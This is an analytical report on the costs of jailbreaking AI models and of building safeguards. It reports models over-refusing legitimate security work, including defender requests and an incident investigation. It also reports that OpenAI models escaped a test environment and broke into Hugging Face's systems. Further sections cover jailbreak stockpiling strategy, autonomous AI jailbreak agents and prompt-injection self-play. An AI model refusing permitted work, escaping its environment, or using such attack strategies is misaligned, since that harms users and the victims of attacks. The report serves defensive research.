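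The simple formula gives only a rough estimate because it assumes that attempts are independent, and they rarely are. A model that resists one jailbreak will often resist similar ones, and an attacker who learns from failures may need fewer attempts than the formula predicts. The developer may also ban the account before the fiftieth attempt. Gray Swan's rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures, because a single success gives an attacker much less than a universal jailbreak does.

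Other rankings broadly agree with FAR.AI's. In August 2026, *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not*, from the security company F5, ranked Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last among the models on F5's index. But F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts the newer Grok 4.7 third. If that improvement also holds under FAR.AI's method, a developer can move from the bottom to near the top in a few releases, and the July costs for Grok are already out of date.

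These rankings can reward a model for refusing too much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index designed to avoid this by combining how often a model refuses harmful requests, including under common jailbreak techniques, with how often it answers harmless ones. That makes it a better guide to what defenders give up, but it doesn't measure the resources an attacker needs.

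### Whether attackers are holding back

Attacks that developers observe may understate the threat if attackers save their best jailbreaks for more capable models. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* presents a simple model in which an attacker has one strong jailbreak and can use it now or wait *d* months. The developer may fix the weakness in the meantime, but the attacker could do more with the same jailbreak on a later model.

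Let *h* be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months in which its chance of still working falls by half. Let *t* be the number of months in which AI capabilities double. The model assumes that each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today, so it is worth twice as much after one doubling and three times as much after two. The expected value of waiting is then:

*U(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t)*

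At the best moment to attack, the expected loss from waiting a little longer equals the expected gain. This happens when *(ln 2/h) × (1 + d/t) = 1/t*, which gives:

*best delay = h/ln 2 − t*

If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. The essay takes *t* to be 4.3 months, based on estimates by METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. With a half-life of 12 months, the best delay is about 13 months.

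| Half-life | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 100% | 1 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 60 months | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

Waiting helps an attacker only if the jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months. Nobody has measured the half-life of jailbreaks that attackers keep secret, and it probably varies a lot. Grok 4.5 resisted all ten of the biological jailbreaks that had been universal on Grok 4.3, but was no more robust in the other domains. An attacker with a biological jailbreak would have been worse off waiting for the new model, while one with a cyber jailbreak might have lost nothing. The last row of the table uses a half-life of five years, the essay's comparison figure for how long secret software flaws typically survive, but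 the resulting delay of almost seven years seems implausible in a field that changes this quickly.

The result also depends on how the value grows. If the value doubled with each doubling of capability, an attacker with a 12-month half-life would wait forever, because the value would always grow faster than the risk. If it leveled off, the attacker would act sooner. METR's measure may be a poor guide to this growth, since a model that can complete tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily earn a criminal twice as much.

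The model also leaves out attackers' impatience. Criminals may need money now, fear arrest, or expect a rival to act first. If an attacker values a gain 5% less for each month of delay, the best delay for a 12-month half-life falls from 13 months to about five.

A more basic problem is that the attacker in the model uses the jailbreak only once. Someone who could use it quietly today and again next year would have little reason to wait unless using it made discovery much more likely. But attackers who can already break a weaker AI model for a few hundred dollars lose less by saving their best jailbreak for a stronger one.

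The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence. Stockpiling is most plausible for patient attackers with large budgets, such as intelligence agencies. If it is happening, the cases that developers catch are a poor guide to what the best attackers can do. UK AISI's and FAR.AI's estimates are less affected, because authorized testers have no reason to save the weaknesses they find. The estimates could still be too high if highly skilled people who now consider AI models too weak to be worth attacking start attacking them later.

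### Whether jailbroken models lose ability

The value of a jailbreak also depends on the quality of the answers it produces. A jailbroken model may give worse answers than the same model would without safeguards, and researchers call this drop in quality the jailbreak tax.

A small loss of accuracy from breaking the safeguards could matter a great deal in a long project. If an attacker needs ten correct answers in a row and each is right 95% of the time, the project succeeds about 60% of the time. If accuracy falls to 85%, it succeeds only about 20% of the time. FAR.AI's test would not detect this difference because its graders score answers for relevance and detail, not correctness.

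*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), by Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, showed that jailbreaks can reduce a model's abilities. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, found that this loss disappears as models become more capable. Timm and colleagues contrast the two papers, whose findings are compatible. One likely explanation is that a jailbreak makes the prompt harder to work with, which affects a weaker model's performance much more than a stronger one's.

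UK AISI's tests support the newer finding, since its jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. According to Penligent, the cyber jailbreaks UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 also appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of hacking ability, even in long tasks where the model used tools. Developers of leading models therefore can't count on the jailbreak tax as an extra defense. If the cost of a jailbreak stays the same while models improve, attackers will get a more capable model for the same money.

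## What it costs to build and run safeguards

Developers' safeguard costs are harder to find out than attackers' costs, because developers publish some of their costs only as percentages and keep others private.

### What developers pay for

A developer pays to design and train a safeguard, and pays again for each new version. A running safeguard uses computing power on every request, including the great majority that are harmless. Staff have to find and repair weaknesses for as long as the model is available.

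Anthropic developed its Constitutional Classifiers mainly to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. They are a well-documented safeguard, but only some of their costs are public.

| Cost | What Anthropic has published | What outsiders have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Training and engineering | The method and the models it started from | Staff time and the computing power for training |
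| Computing on each request | The percentage added to the cost of running the model | The amount in dollars |
| Red-teaming and repairs | Hours of outside testing and total rewards | Salaries and the cost of repairs |
| Blocked legitimate requests | The share of traffic refused | What the refusals cost users |

The rewards understate the cost of testing. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for each report of a jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 183 active participants spent roughly 4,720 hours on the work. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour. At $150 an hour, the same work would have cost about $708,000. The hourly figure is low because the rewards depended on success, and it excludes the cost of the staff who ran the program.

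Some of the engineering work goes into the service around the classifier. In one case, a bug let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time). This made it look as if a participant had found a universal jailbreak. A developer therefore has to test the whole service, since even a perfect classifier can't block an answer if the service keeps sending it after the flag.

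Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is especially expensive to test, because each test requires training a model from scratch. Adam Gleave, chief executive of FAR.AI, estimates in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that one run costs about $100,000 for a near-copy of Nvidia's small Nemotron Nano model and about $2 million for a model with 120 billion parameters. He thinks developers avoid such filtering because they don't want to interfere with the most expensive stage of training.

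Safeguards also take time to develop, and Gleave estimates that they need roughly a year of iteration before they are ready for general use. Anthropic's history fits this estimate, since it had been publishing work on its classifiers for about 17 months when it released Fable 5, one of the two models that resisted all of FAR.AI's jailbreaks. A competitor that starts late can copy published methods, but spending more may not make up for all of the lost time.

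### Training a classifier from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe how Anthropic trains the classifiers:

1. Staff write a "constitution," a list of the kinds of content the classifier should allow and block.
2. A model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, generates requests of every kind on the list, along with harmless and harmful answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
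3. Software translates and paraphrases these examples, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Automated red-teaming adds more attacks.
4. The developers add harmless requests written by contractors, to reduce false alarms.
5. They train language models on the labeled examples, then choose the thresholds that catch the most attacks while keeping false alarms below a set limit.

The output classifier scores an answer after every token and stops it as soon as the score passes the threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as the model generates it, instead of waiting until it is complete.

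Written rules let staff respond to a new threat, such as a new kind of weapon, by revising the rules and generating new examples, which is much faster than collecting and labeling thousands of real conversations. But robustness still takes computing power, because classifiers in Anthropic's tests caught more attacks when they were larger or trained on more data.

### From the first generation to the next

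Anthropic published the first generation in January 2025 and its successor a year later.

| | First generation (2025) | Next generation (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Human red-teaming | About 4,720 hours on a prototype and 3,700 in a public demonstration | About 1,700 hours |
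| Breaches found | No universal jailbreak of the prototype, one in the demonstration | One serious breach, no universal jailbreak |

The first-generation figures come from two different systems. The prototype that withstood 4,720 hours of human attacks refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for practical use. Anthropic then built a more practical version, which produced the computing and refusal figures, but the paper reports only automated attacks on that version. No single system had been shown to combine the prototype's record against human attackers with a low refusal rate.

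In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a model guarded by the classifiers to answer eight questions. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four of the 339 participants had done so by the end of the seventh, one of them with a clearly universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The task was easier than a real attack because Anthropic graded the answers automatically and made no repairs during the week.

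*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a fairer comparison by measuring both generations the same way. It counts a breach as serious if an attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 serious breaches of the older system in 695,000 attempts (about 19 per million) and one of the new system in 198,000 attempts (about five per million).

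This suggests a large improvement but doesn't prove one. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. But the new system's test was harder, because Anthropic had raised the top reward to $35,000 and given the red-teamers practice questions with grading guides.

The new system's clean record may partly reflect who was attacking it. Participants in the reward program found no universal jailbreak of an intermediate version, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

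Refusals probably fell by about a third, less than the 87% Anthropic reports. The 87% is the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and is not statistically significant. When Anthropic measured its re-created older system on real traffic, the refusal rate was 0.073%. Comparing that rate with 0.05% probably gives the better estimate because both figures cover at least a week of real use.

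The saving in computing is much clearer, and simple arithmetic explains most of it. Suppose running the large classifier on an exchange takes one unit of computing. In the intermediate version, a classifier about a third the size checked everything and passed on 10% to the large one, for an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. In the final version, a linear probe that uses almost no computing does the first check and passes on about 5.5%. The average is therefore about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the intermediate version's, which matches the eightfold saving Anthropic measured.

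*Constitutional Classifiers++* uses Google's Gemma 3 models to show how little compute probes require. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion.

Cost elasticity can't describe this change, which came from a better technique and not from extra spending.

### What the missing figures do to the cost ratio

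If a company spends $1 billion a year running a model, first-generation classifiers on all its traffic would add $237 million a year, and the next generation would add about $10 million. The company might also spend $10 million on staff and training, and $150,000 on rewards, the amount Anthropic paid across its first program and the demonstration.

For the attacker's side, testers found four universal jailbreaks of the re-created older system, after an average of 27 hours each. At $150 an hour, that is about $4,050. The cost ratio then depends almost entirely on which of the defender's costs we include:

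| Defender's costs included | Total | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | $150,000 | 0.027 |
| Rewards, staff and training | $10.15 million | 0.0004 |
| All of these and a year of computing | $247 million | 0.000016 |

The smallest ratio is less than a thousandth of the largest, even though the attack and the safeguards are the same. A ratio calculated from published dollar amounts will make defense look far cheaper than it is.

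If the company moves to the next generation and attacks become no cheaper, its total falls to about $20 million and the ratio rises about twelvefold. Research on the new system would have had to cost more than $200 million to cancel this gain within the year, which seems implausible for a project whose paper has 29 authors. We can therefore be more confident that Anthropic's work shifted the balance toward defense than about the level of the ratio.

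### What other defenses cost

Anthropic can design the model, the classifiers and the service to work together. Researchers who test defenses that anyone can add to a model have often found worse trade-offs.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (July 2026) tested 11 defenses on six small open-weight models from 2024, using five sets of test questions. The table shows some of the results for one of those models, Mistral 7B.

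| Defense | How it works | Harmful requests accepted | Ordinary harmless requests fully refused | Math questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 28% | 2% | 55% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text with statistically unusual wording | 27.5% | 43% | 55% |
| LlamaGuard | Checks the answer with a separate classifier | 25.5% | 2% | 55% |
| SmoothLLM | Runs several altered copies of the request | 27.5% | 3.5% | 44% |
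| Intention Analysis | Has the model analyze the user's intention first | 14% | 3% | 1% |
| Self-Defend | Has the model examine the request for danger first | 1% | 68% | 1% |

Self-Defend stopped nearly all the harmful requests, but it also made the model useless for most other purposes. LlamaGuard had little effect on math performance but cut accuracy on legal questions from 24% to 9%. SmoothLLM increased the time and energy per answer by more than 400% on another model, Llama 3.1 8B.

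The study recommends the perplexity filter for general-purpose assistants because it takes little compute and preserves accuracy. That recommendation is hard to accept because, in the study's own results, the filter refused more than 40% of ordinary questions on every model and barely reduced harmful answers. The study also tested safety with openly harmful requests rather than jailbreaks, so its results probably understate the value of SmoothLLM, which is designed to disrupt jailbreaks.

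Using more tokens and time on each request doesn't reliably give more protection. Xu and colleagues measured how much of each five defenses used. CircuitBreaker, which retrains the model, used no extra tokens. LlamaGuard used about 640 and added 0.8 seconds. Aligner, which rewrites the model's answers, used about 2,280 and added almost 30 seconds. Yet it reduced the success of one multi-turn attack by 65% on one model and by less than 2% on another. Retraining adds little to each request, but the developer has to repeat it for every new model.

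Combinations of defenses do better than single ones. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, started with 19 attacks and 15 defenses, chose five representative attacks, and looked for combinations of defenses that stopped them without making the model much less useful. The smallest combination they recommend, two input filters with about 7 billion parameters in total, cut attack success by 87% with no noticeable delay. The largest, with six components and 43 billion parameters, cut it by 97% but added about two seconds to each answer. The largest combination has about six times as many parameters as the smallest and lets through about a fifth as many attacks.

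The recommended combinations made answers 8–10% less useful, as judged by another AI model. The smallest combination reduced usefulness slightly more than the largest, so choosing the right defenses mattered more than using few of them. On two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the combinations cut attack success by 85–100%. They also blocked 1.2–8% of harmless requests, but these were test questions written to resemble dangerous ones, so the rates can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.05% rate on ordinary traffic.

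Luo and Han tested only single-message attacks, which they chose for their success against unguarded models. An attacker who studied a particular combination would probably do better. They also left out the leading models, because the attacks almost never worked on them in early trials.

### Why a small false-alarm rate blocks so many people

Suppose one request in a million is harmful, and a classifier catches every harmful request but wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block one harmful request and about a thousand harmless ones, so more than 99.9% of the requests it blocks would be harmless.

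In general, if a share *p* of requests is harmful, and the classifier catches a share *d* of those and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the rest, then:

*harmless requests blocked for each harmful one caught = f(1 − p) / (dp)*

If one request in a million is harmful, a classifier with a 0.1% false-alarm rate produces about 1,000 false alarms for each harmful request. Halving the rate to 0.05% reduces that to about 500. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the 0.1% rate produces only about ten. The same classifier can therefore be reasonable for screening a group of suspicious accounts but very wasteful for screening the general public.

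Anthropic's second check reduces wrongful blocks. At the rates the company measured, its probe would send about 55,000 out of a million requests to the second check, but the system would refuse only about 500.

Whether a thousand wrongful blocks are too many depends on the harm prevented. If each one wastes $2 of a user's time, they cost $2,000. That is worth paying to stop a request that would have contributed to a biological attack, but not one that would have led to a $100 fraud.

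An average false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between users. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for questions about chemistry. If scientists sent 1% of all requests and received all the false alarms, an overall false-alarm rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of their requests were wrongly blocked. A chemist who asked 20 questions a day would be blocked about once a day.

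### Why cybersecurity is harder than biology

Developers can widen the safety margin around a dangerous subject, but how much this affects legitimate users depends on how easily harmless requests can be distinguished from dangerous ones. Gleave says that wide margins work for biology but can't work for cybersecurity. When he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service treated it as a biology question and switched him to a weaker model. This was a nuisance, but few customers depend on such answers. By contrast, the code for a rootkit, which is malware that hides deep inside a computer's operating system, is similar to the code for an ordinary hardware driver. Developers also earn much of their revenue from programming.

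Suppose a wide margin blocks one in five harmless requests in a subject. If biology makes up 0.5% of a company's traffic, the margin blocks 0.1% of all requests. If programming makes up 40%, the same margin blocks 8%, which few companies could tolerate.

According to The Cognitive Revolution, this difference also helps explain why Grok and Gemini resisted biological jailbreaks better than chemical ones. Developers started with biology, where the line between safe and dangerous questions is clearer. International agreements name the main chemical weapons, so the sensitive knowledge is how to manufacture them, and much of that is also useful to industry. Anthropic evidently decided that its margin was too wide even in biology, since it loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August.

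F5 notes that Anthropic acknowledges the cybersecurity classifier it added before restoring access to Fable 5 also flags some legitimate coding requests. Users whose requests are flagged get a weaker model's answer instead of none, which makes each false alarm less disruptive.

Security workers are the most exposed to such mistakes because their work often looks like an attack. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, analyzed 2,390 requests to AI models from a US competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them outright. The refusals were concentrated in some of the most important tasks:

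| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analyzing logs | 0% |

Models were 2.7 times as likely to refuse requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload". Saying that the work was authorized also made refusal more likely. When the researchers removed such statements from a set of requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell suggests that the models treated a claim of authorization as a sign of danger. Some suspicion is reasonable, since an intruder can make the same claim, but here it only hurt defenders. The results come from a student competition and from models available by early 2026, so current refusal rates may be quite different.

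An intrusion in July 2026 showed the same problem. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To investigate, Hugging Face's staff had to have an AI model analyze large numbers of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards on commercial models blocked these requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers.

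It is unclear how much harm the refusals did. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, says the switch delayed the response. But Hugging Face still finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days, and running the model in-house kept the attackers' data and stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face was unusually well prepared because its business is running open-weight models, and most companies would have had more trouble.

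Cisco Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep a less restricted model in reserve. Teams must then pay for a second system, and buying the hardware to run it privately can take months. Because security teams bear these costs, a cost ratio based only on the AI developer's spending leaves them out. Vetted access programs can reduce the costs, but only for teams that enroll before an intrusion begins.

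## How automation and computing power change both sides

Attackers and developers can both replace human effort with computing. Howe and colleagues, in a study released as a preprint in 2024 and presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, made the most direct measurement so far of how this affects the balance. They counted the computing each side used on the same models, so they could plot the percentage by which one side's computing must grow to offset a given percentage increase in the other's. Nobody has published such a measurement for a commercial model.

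### Attack and defense computing in small models

Howe and colleagues studied open-weight models from two families, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. In six of their seven tasks, the model sorts text into one of two categories, such as deciding whether an email is spam. An attack succeeds if it makes the model misclassify text that it classified correctly before. In the seventh task, the model has to refuse harmful questions. Classification makes it clear whether an attack succeeded, and even the smallest models do most of these tasks well, so models of different sizes can be compared fairly.

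The defense was adversarial training, in repeated rounds:

1. An automated attack produces 200 new examples aimed at the current version of the model.
2. The researchers add these to a pool, then draw 1,000 training examples from the pool and from ordinary text. They favor recent attacks and those the model handles badly.
3. They train the model on these examples, save a copy, and start the next round with a stronger attack.

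On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size.

The central graph plots the computing an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computing the defender has used for adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a slope of 1 means the attacker has to double its computing whenever the defender does. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker could maintain that success rate by increasing its computing by a smaller percentage than the defender did.

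Suppose the slope is 0.5. When the defender doubles its computing, the attacker needs only 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as much as before to succeed equally often. An attacker who also doubles its computing will succeed more often. To double the computing an attacker needs, the defender has to use four times as much as before, and a tenfold increase takes a hundred times as much.

These slopes describe a shift toward offense, but the absolute amounts of computing in the same experiments were less favorable to attackers. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the computing spent on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, succeeded about half the time against undefended models. Adversarial training that used ten times as much computing as one such attack cut the success rate to below 10%. An attacker would then need more than ten such attacks per success, on average,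 and so would use more computing than the defender had. The cost ratio is therefore above 1, although each success yields only one misclassified email, not a reusable jailbreak.

### Why larger models might reverse the advantage

Each line on the graph shows one model as its developer adds more adversarial training. Developers also replace their models with larger ones, which take more computing power to attack. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continues, attacks will eventually need more computing power than defense.

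A later analysis of their data, Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), supports this. Canale calculated how much adversarial training each model needed on the spam task to keep an attack of fixed length from succeeding more than 10% of the time. The computing required grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much defensive computing, while the same attack needs about ten times as much because every step runs the larger model. The ratio of attack computing to defensive computing therefore grows by a factor of about 2.5.

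The result is encouraging for developers but has two weaknesses. The smaller models trained for more rounds, against attacks that grew stronger more slowly, which may have inflated their compute use and made the trend look too favorable. Much of the attacker's extra compute goes to running a larger model, and attackers may be able to avoid this.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found that the extra computing needed to attack a larger model depends heavily on the method. They measured the computing needed to reach 50% success against models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The method that needed the most computing, which requires access to the model's parameters, took 20 times as much on the larger model. Most of that increase comes from running the larger model, which has 14 times as many parameters. A method that reuses standard templates and needs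 little computing took only 2.8 times as much. Attackers can also prepare the first kind of attack on one model and use it on another, although this worked for only 15% of requests in the one test of it.

Unfamiliar attacks are a more serious problem for adversarial training. Howe and colleagues found that training against a strong attack also protected models of every size from a weaker one. When the attack altered a slightly different part of the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones stopped improving. When it altered a very different part, no model resisted it reliably. Canale reports a similar limit in models trained only against a weak attack. The best of them still failed against a stronger attack 15–35% of the time, depending on the task, so none of the amounts of computing power tested was enough to meet the 10% target.

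It is unclear how far these results apply to leading models, which are much larger, write long answers, and are protected by classifiers and monitors. The strongest attack in the study also needed access to the model's parameters, which users of a closed model lack. These differences mostly favor the defender. But leading models have to handle far more kinds of request than a spam filter does, so attackers have more unfamiliar approaches to try. No public study appears to have drawn the same graph for a leading model, and Canale makes no claim about such models.

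### AI models as attackers

The attacks in these experiments were search programs. Attackers can also use an AI model that converses with the target and changes its approach after each refusal. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models initial instructions and let them attack nine widely used models without further supervision. The researchers report an overall success rate of 97.14% on 70 harmful requests, and conclude that jailbreaking has become inexpensive and accessible to non-experts.

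The 97.14% figure is 68 out of 70, which suggests that a request counted as broken if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded. If so, the average pairing would have had a lower success rate. The figure is good evidence that an attacker who can try several models will usually find one that answers, but it is little evidence of how well the best-defended target resists attack.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from 22 open-weight models and used them to attack 29 target models, in more than 600 combinations. More capable attackers did better, but success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. An attacker's skill in subjects such as psychology predicted its success better than its skill in science and engineering did, perhaps because these attacks rely on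 persuasion.

Their formula predicts the success rate *s* from the scores of the attacker (*a*) and the target (*t*) on a test of general knowledge and reasoning:

*ln(s/(1 − s)) = 1.73 × [ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t))] − 0.79*

The success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the best of four attack methods succeeds at least once in up to 25 attempts. The table applies the formula to a target that scores 80%.

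| Attacker's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 65% |

At 10 cents an attempt, 25 attempts would cost $2.50 per request, so an attacker could afford to try even with the 8% chance of success. But if the developer replaces the target with one that scores 90%, the strongest attacker's chance falls from 65% to 31%. The balance in this model therefore depends on whether attackers' models improve faster than the target does. A deployed system that isn't updated becomes easier to break each time someone releases a better open-weight model.

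The same formula predicts that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. That forecast assumes people attack roughly as these models do. This is doubtful, because people apply what they learn from one successful attack to others. General ability is also an imperfect measure of attacking ability, since a developer can train a model specifically to attack.

### Automated defense

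*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI uses on a large scale to test and train its other models. The attacking model specializes in prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make that model act against its user. Prompt injection differs from misuse, where the user is the attacker, but developers can automate the search for weaknesses to both in much the same way.

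GPT-Red learns by self-play, in which the attacker and several defending models train against one another. In each round, the defender gets an ordinary task and GPT-Red gets a harmful goal. GPT-Red may change a small part of what the defender reads. It tries out attacks, observes the defender's reactions and submits its best attempt. Automated checks reject attacks that a real outsider couldn't carry out. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and still completing its task, so it earns no reward by refusing everything.

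OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* explains that earlier automated methods often repeated known attacks or produced new ones that didn't work. GPT-Red's attacks also collapsed into a narrow range in early trials with a single defender. Using many defenders with different strengths solved this problem because GPT-Red had to look for each one's weaknesses.

Training GPT-Red took about as much computing as OpenAI uses for a recent flagship model's reinforcement learning stage, in which the model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider. They also found that GPT-5.5, without special training or practice on the target, did about as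 well as the human red-teamers. Outsiders who wanted to use GPT-5.5 this way might have to jailbreak it first.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a class of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. The same class works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. On OpenAI's hardest test of prompt injections typed directly into the conversation, Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce the model's abilities or make it refuse more harmless requests.

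As with the small models, unfamiliar attacks succeeded more often. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But when Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on especially strong attacks and on kinds of task they had left out of its training, it failed on between 11% and just under 50% of the attacks. Grading errors account for some of these failures, and the two sets of tests differ in other ways, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

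GPT-Red is weaker evidence about misuse, because it has had less training on jailbreaks that seek harmful information and on attacks spread over several messages. UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its launch. A developer could apply the same method to misuse, and OpenAI plans to expand that part of the training, but no one has yet published a measurement of how much more effort a universal jailbreak would then take.

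Automated defense also draws on attacks by people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan, UK AISI and elsewhere, describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks, about 62,000 of which succeeded. The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 per success, which makes such contests a cheap source of training data. Gray Swan now runs them regularly, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of one contest between late 2025 and August 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) explains that participating developers receive all the attacks on their own models, while the public release leaves most of them out, so developers learn far more from these contests than criminals do.

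Developers also use AI to write training examples for classifiers, as Anthropic does with its Constitutional Classifiers, and this shortens the time between discovering a jailbreak and blocking it. Suppose developers used to need four weeks to fix each jailbreak and now need one. An attacker whose project takes 24 weeks then needs 24 jailbreaks instead of six. Automation would have to cut the price of each jailbreak by three quarters to keep the attacker's total cost the same.

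### Whether smarter models become safer by themselves

Developers might not need all this effort if more capable models became better at recognizing malicious requests. Davies recalls that people expected this when he started working on jailbreaks, but the evidence for it so far is poor. He compared the robustness of models in the Gray Swan competition with their scores on a difficult science test and found an R² of 0.097, which means that differences in capability account for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. The more capable models were slightly more robust, but with 22 models, a relationship this weak could easily arise by chance.

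Among individual models, too, robustness does not closely track size or ability. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* notes that GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust, and that o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but quite different robustness. Davies contrasts the small effects of size and ability with the fortyfold rise in the time his team needed for a biological jailbreak, which he credits to developers' investment in defenses.

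Panfilov and colleagues seem to disagree, because a target's capability predicted its vulnerability well in their tests, with an R² of 0.83. But they left out four early Llama models that were far more robust than their capability suggested, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. Their targets also ranged from very weak models to leading ones, and their attackers were AI models that the best targets could outmatch. The competition covered a narrower range of models and used human attackers. Capability probably helps a model against less capable attackers, but it explains little about which leading models withstand skilled people.

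Howe and colleagues' experiments support this reading. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. On one task, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against a model with 12 billion parameters. But on the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size helped more consistently once adversarial training began, because larger models needed fewer examples to learn the same resistance.

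Further training can make a model less safe. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model after successive stages of training and found it most robust after the first, in which it learned from example answers. After two more stages with other objectives, the template method's success rate rose from 50% to 90%.

Giving a model more time to reason before it answers has had mixed results too. It helped one model slightly in the Gray Swan competition and did almost nothing for another. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments with image-based attacks, extra computing while answering protected models more if they had already had some adversarial training. If that holds more widely, extra reasoning time adds to a developer's work on robustness but can't replace it.

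### Who gains more when both sides automate

Most developers of leading models have far more computing power than the people attacking them, and few criminals could afford a training run like GPT-Red's. This advantage matters little when attackers can break a model with little computing. Against the 7-billion-parameter model that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested, the template method needed about an eighteenth as much computing as the most demanding method. The advantage matters more for models like Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted all of FAR.AI's fixed jailbreaks. Attackers have to search for new jailbreaks for these models, and a longer search costs more and gives the developer more chances to notice it.

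Attackers have an advantage because they can study a safeguard after the developer has committed to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), cited by Ehghaghi and colleagues, showed that attacks designed around particular defenses beat 12 recent ones more than 90% of the time. Those defenses had almost never failed in their original tests. GPT-5.6 is an example of why such tests mislead. It resisted every human attack replayed from an earlier competition, but the attackers had developed those attacks against older models.

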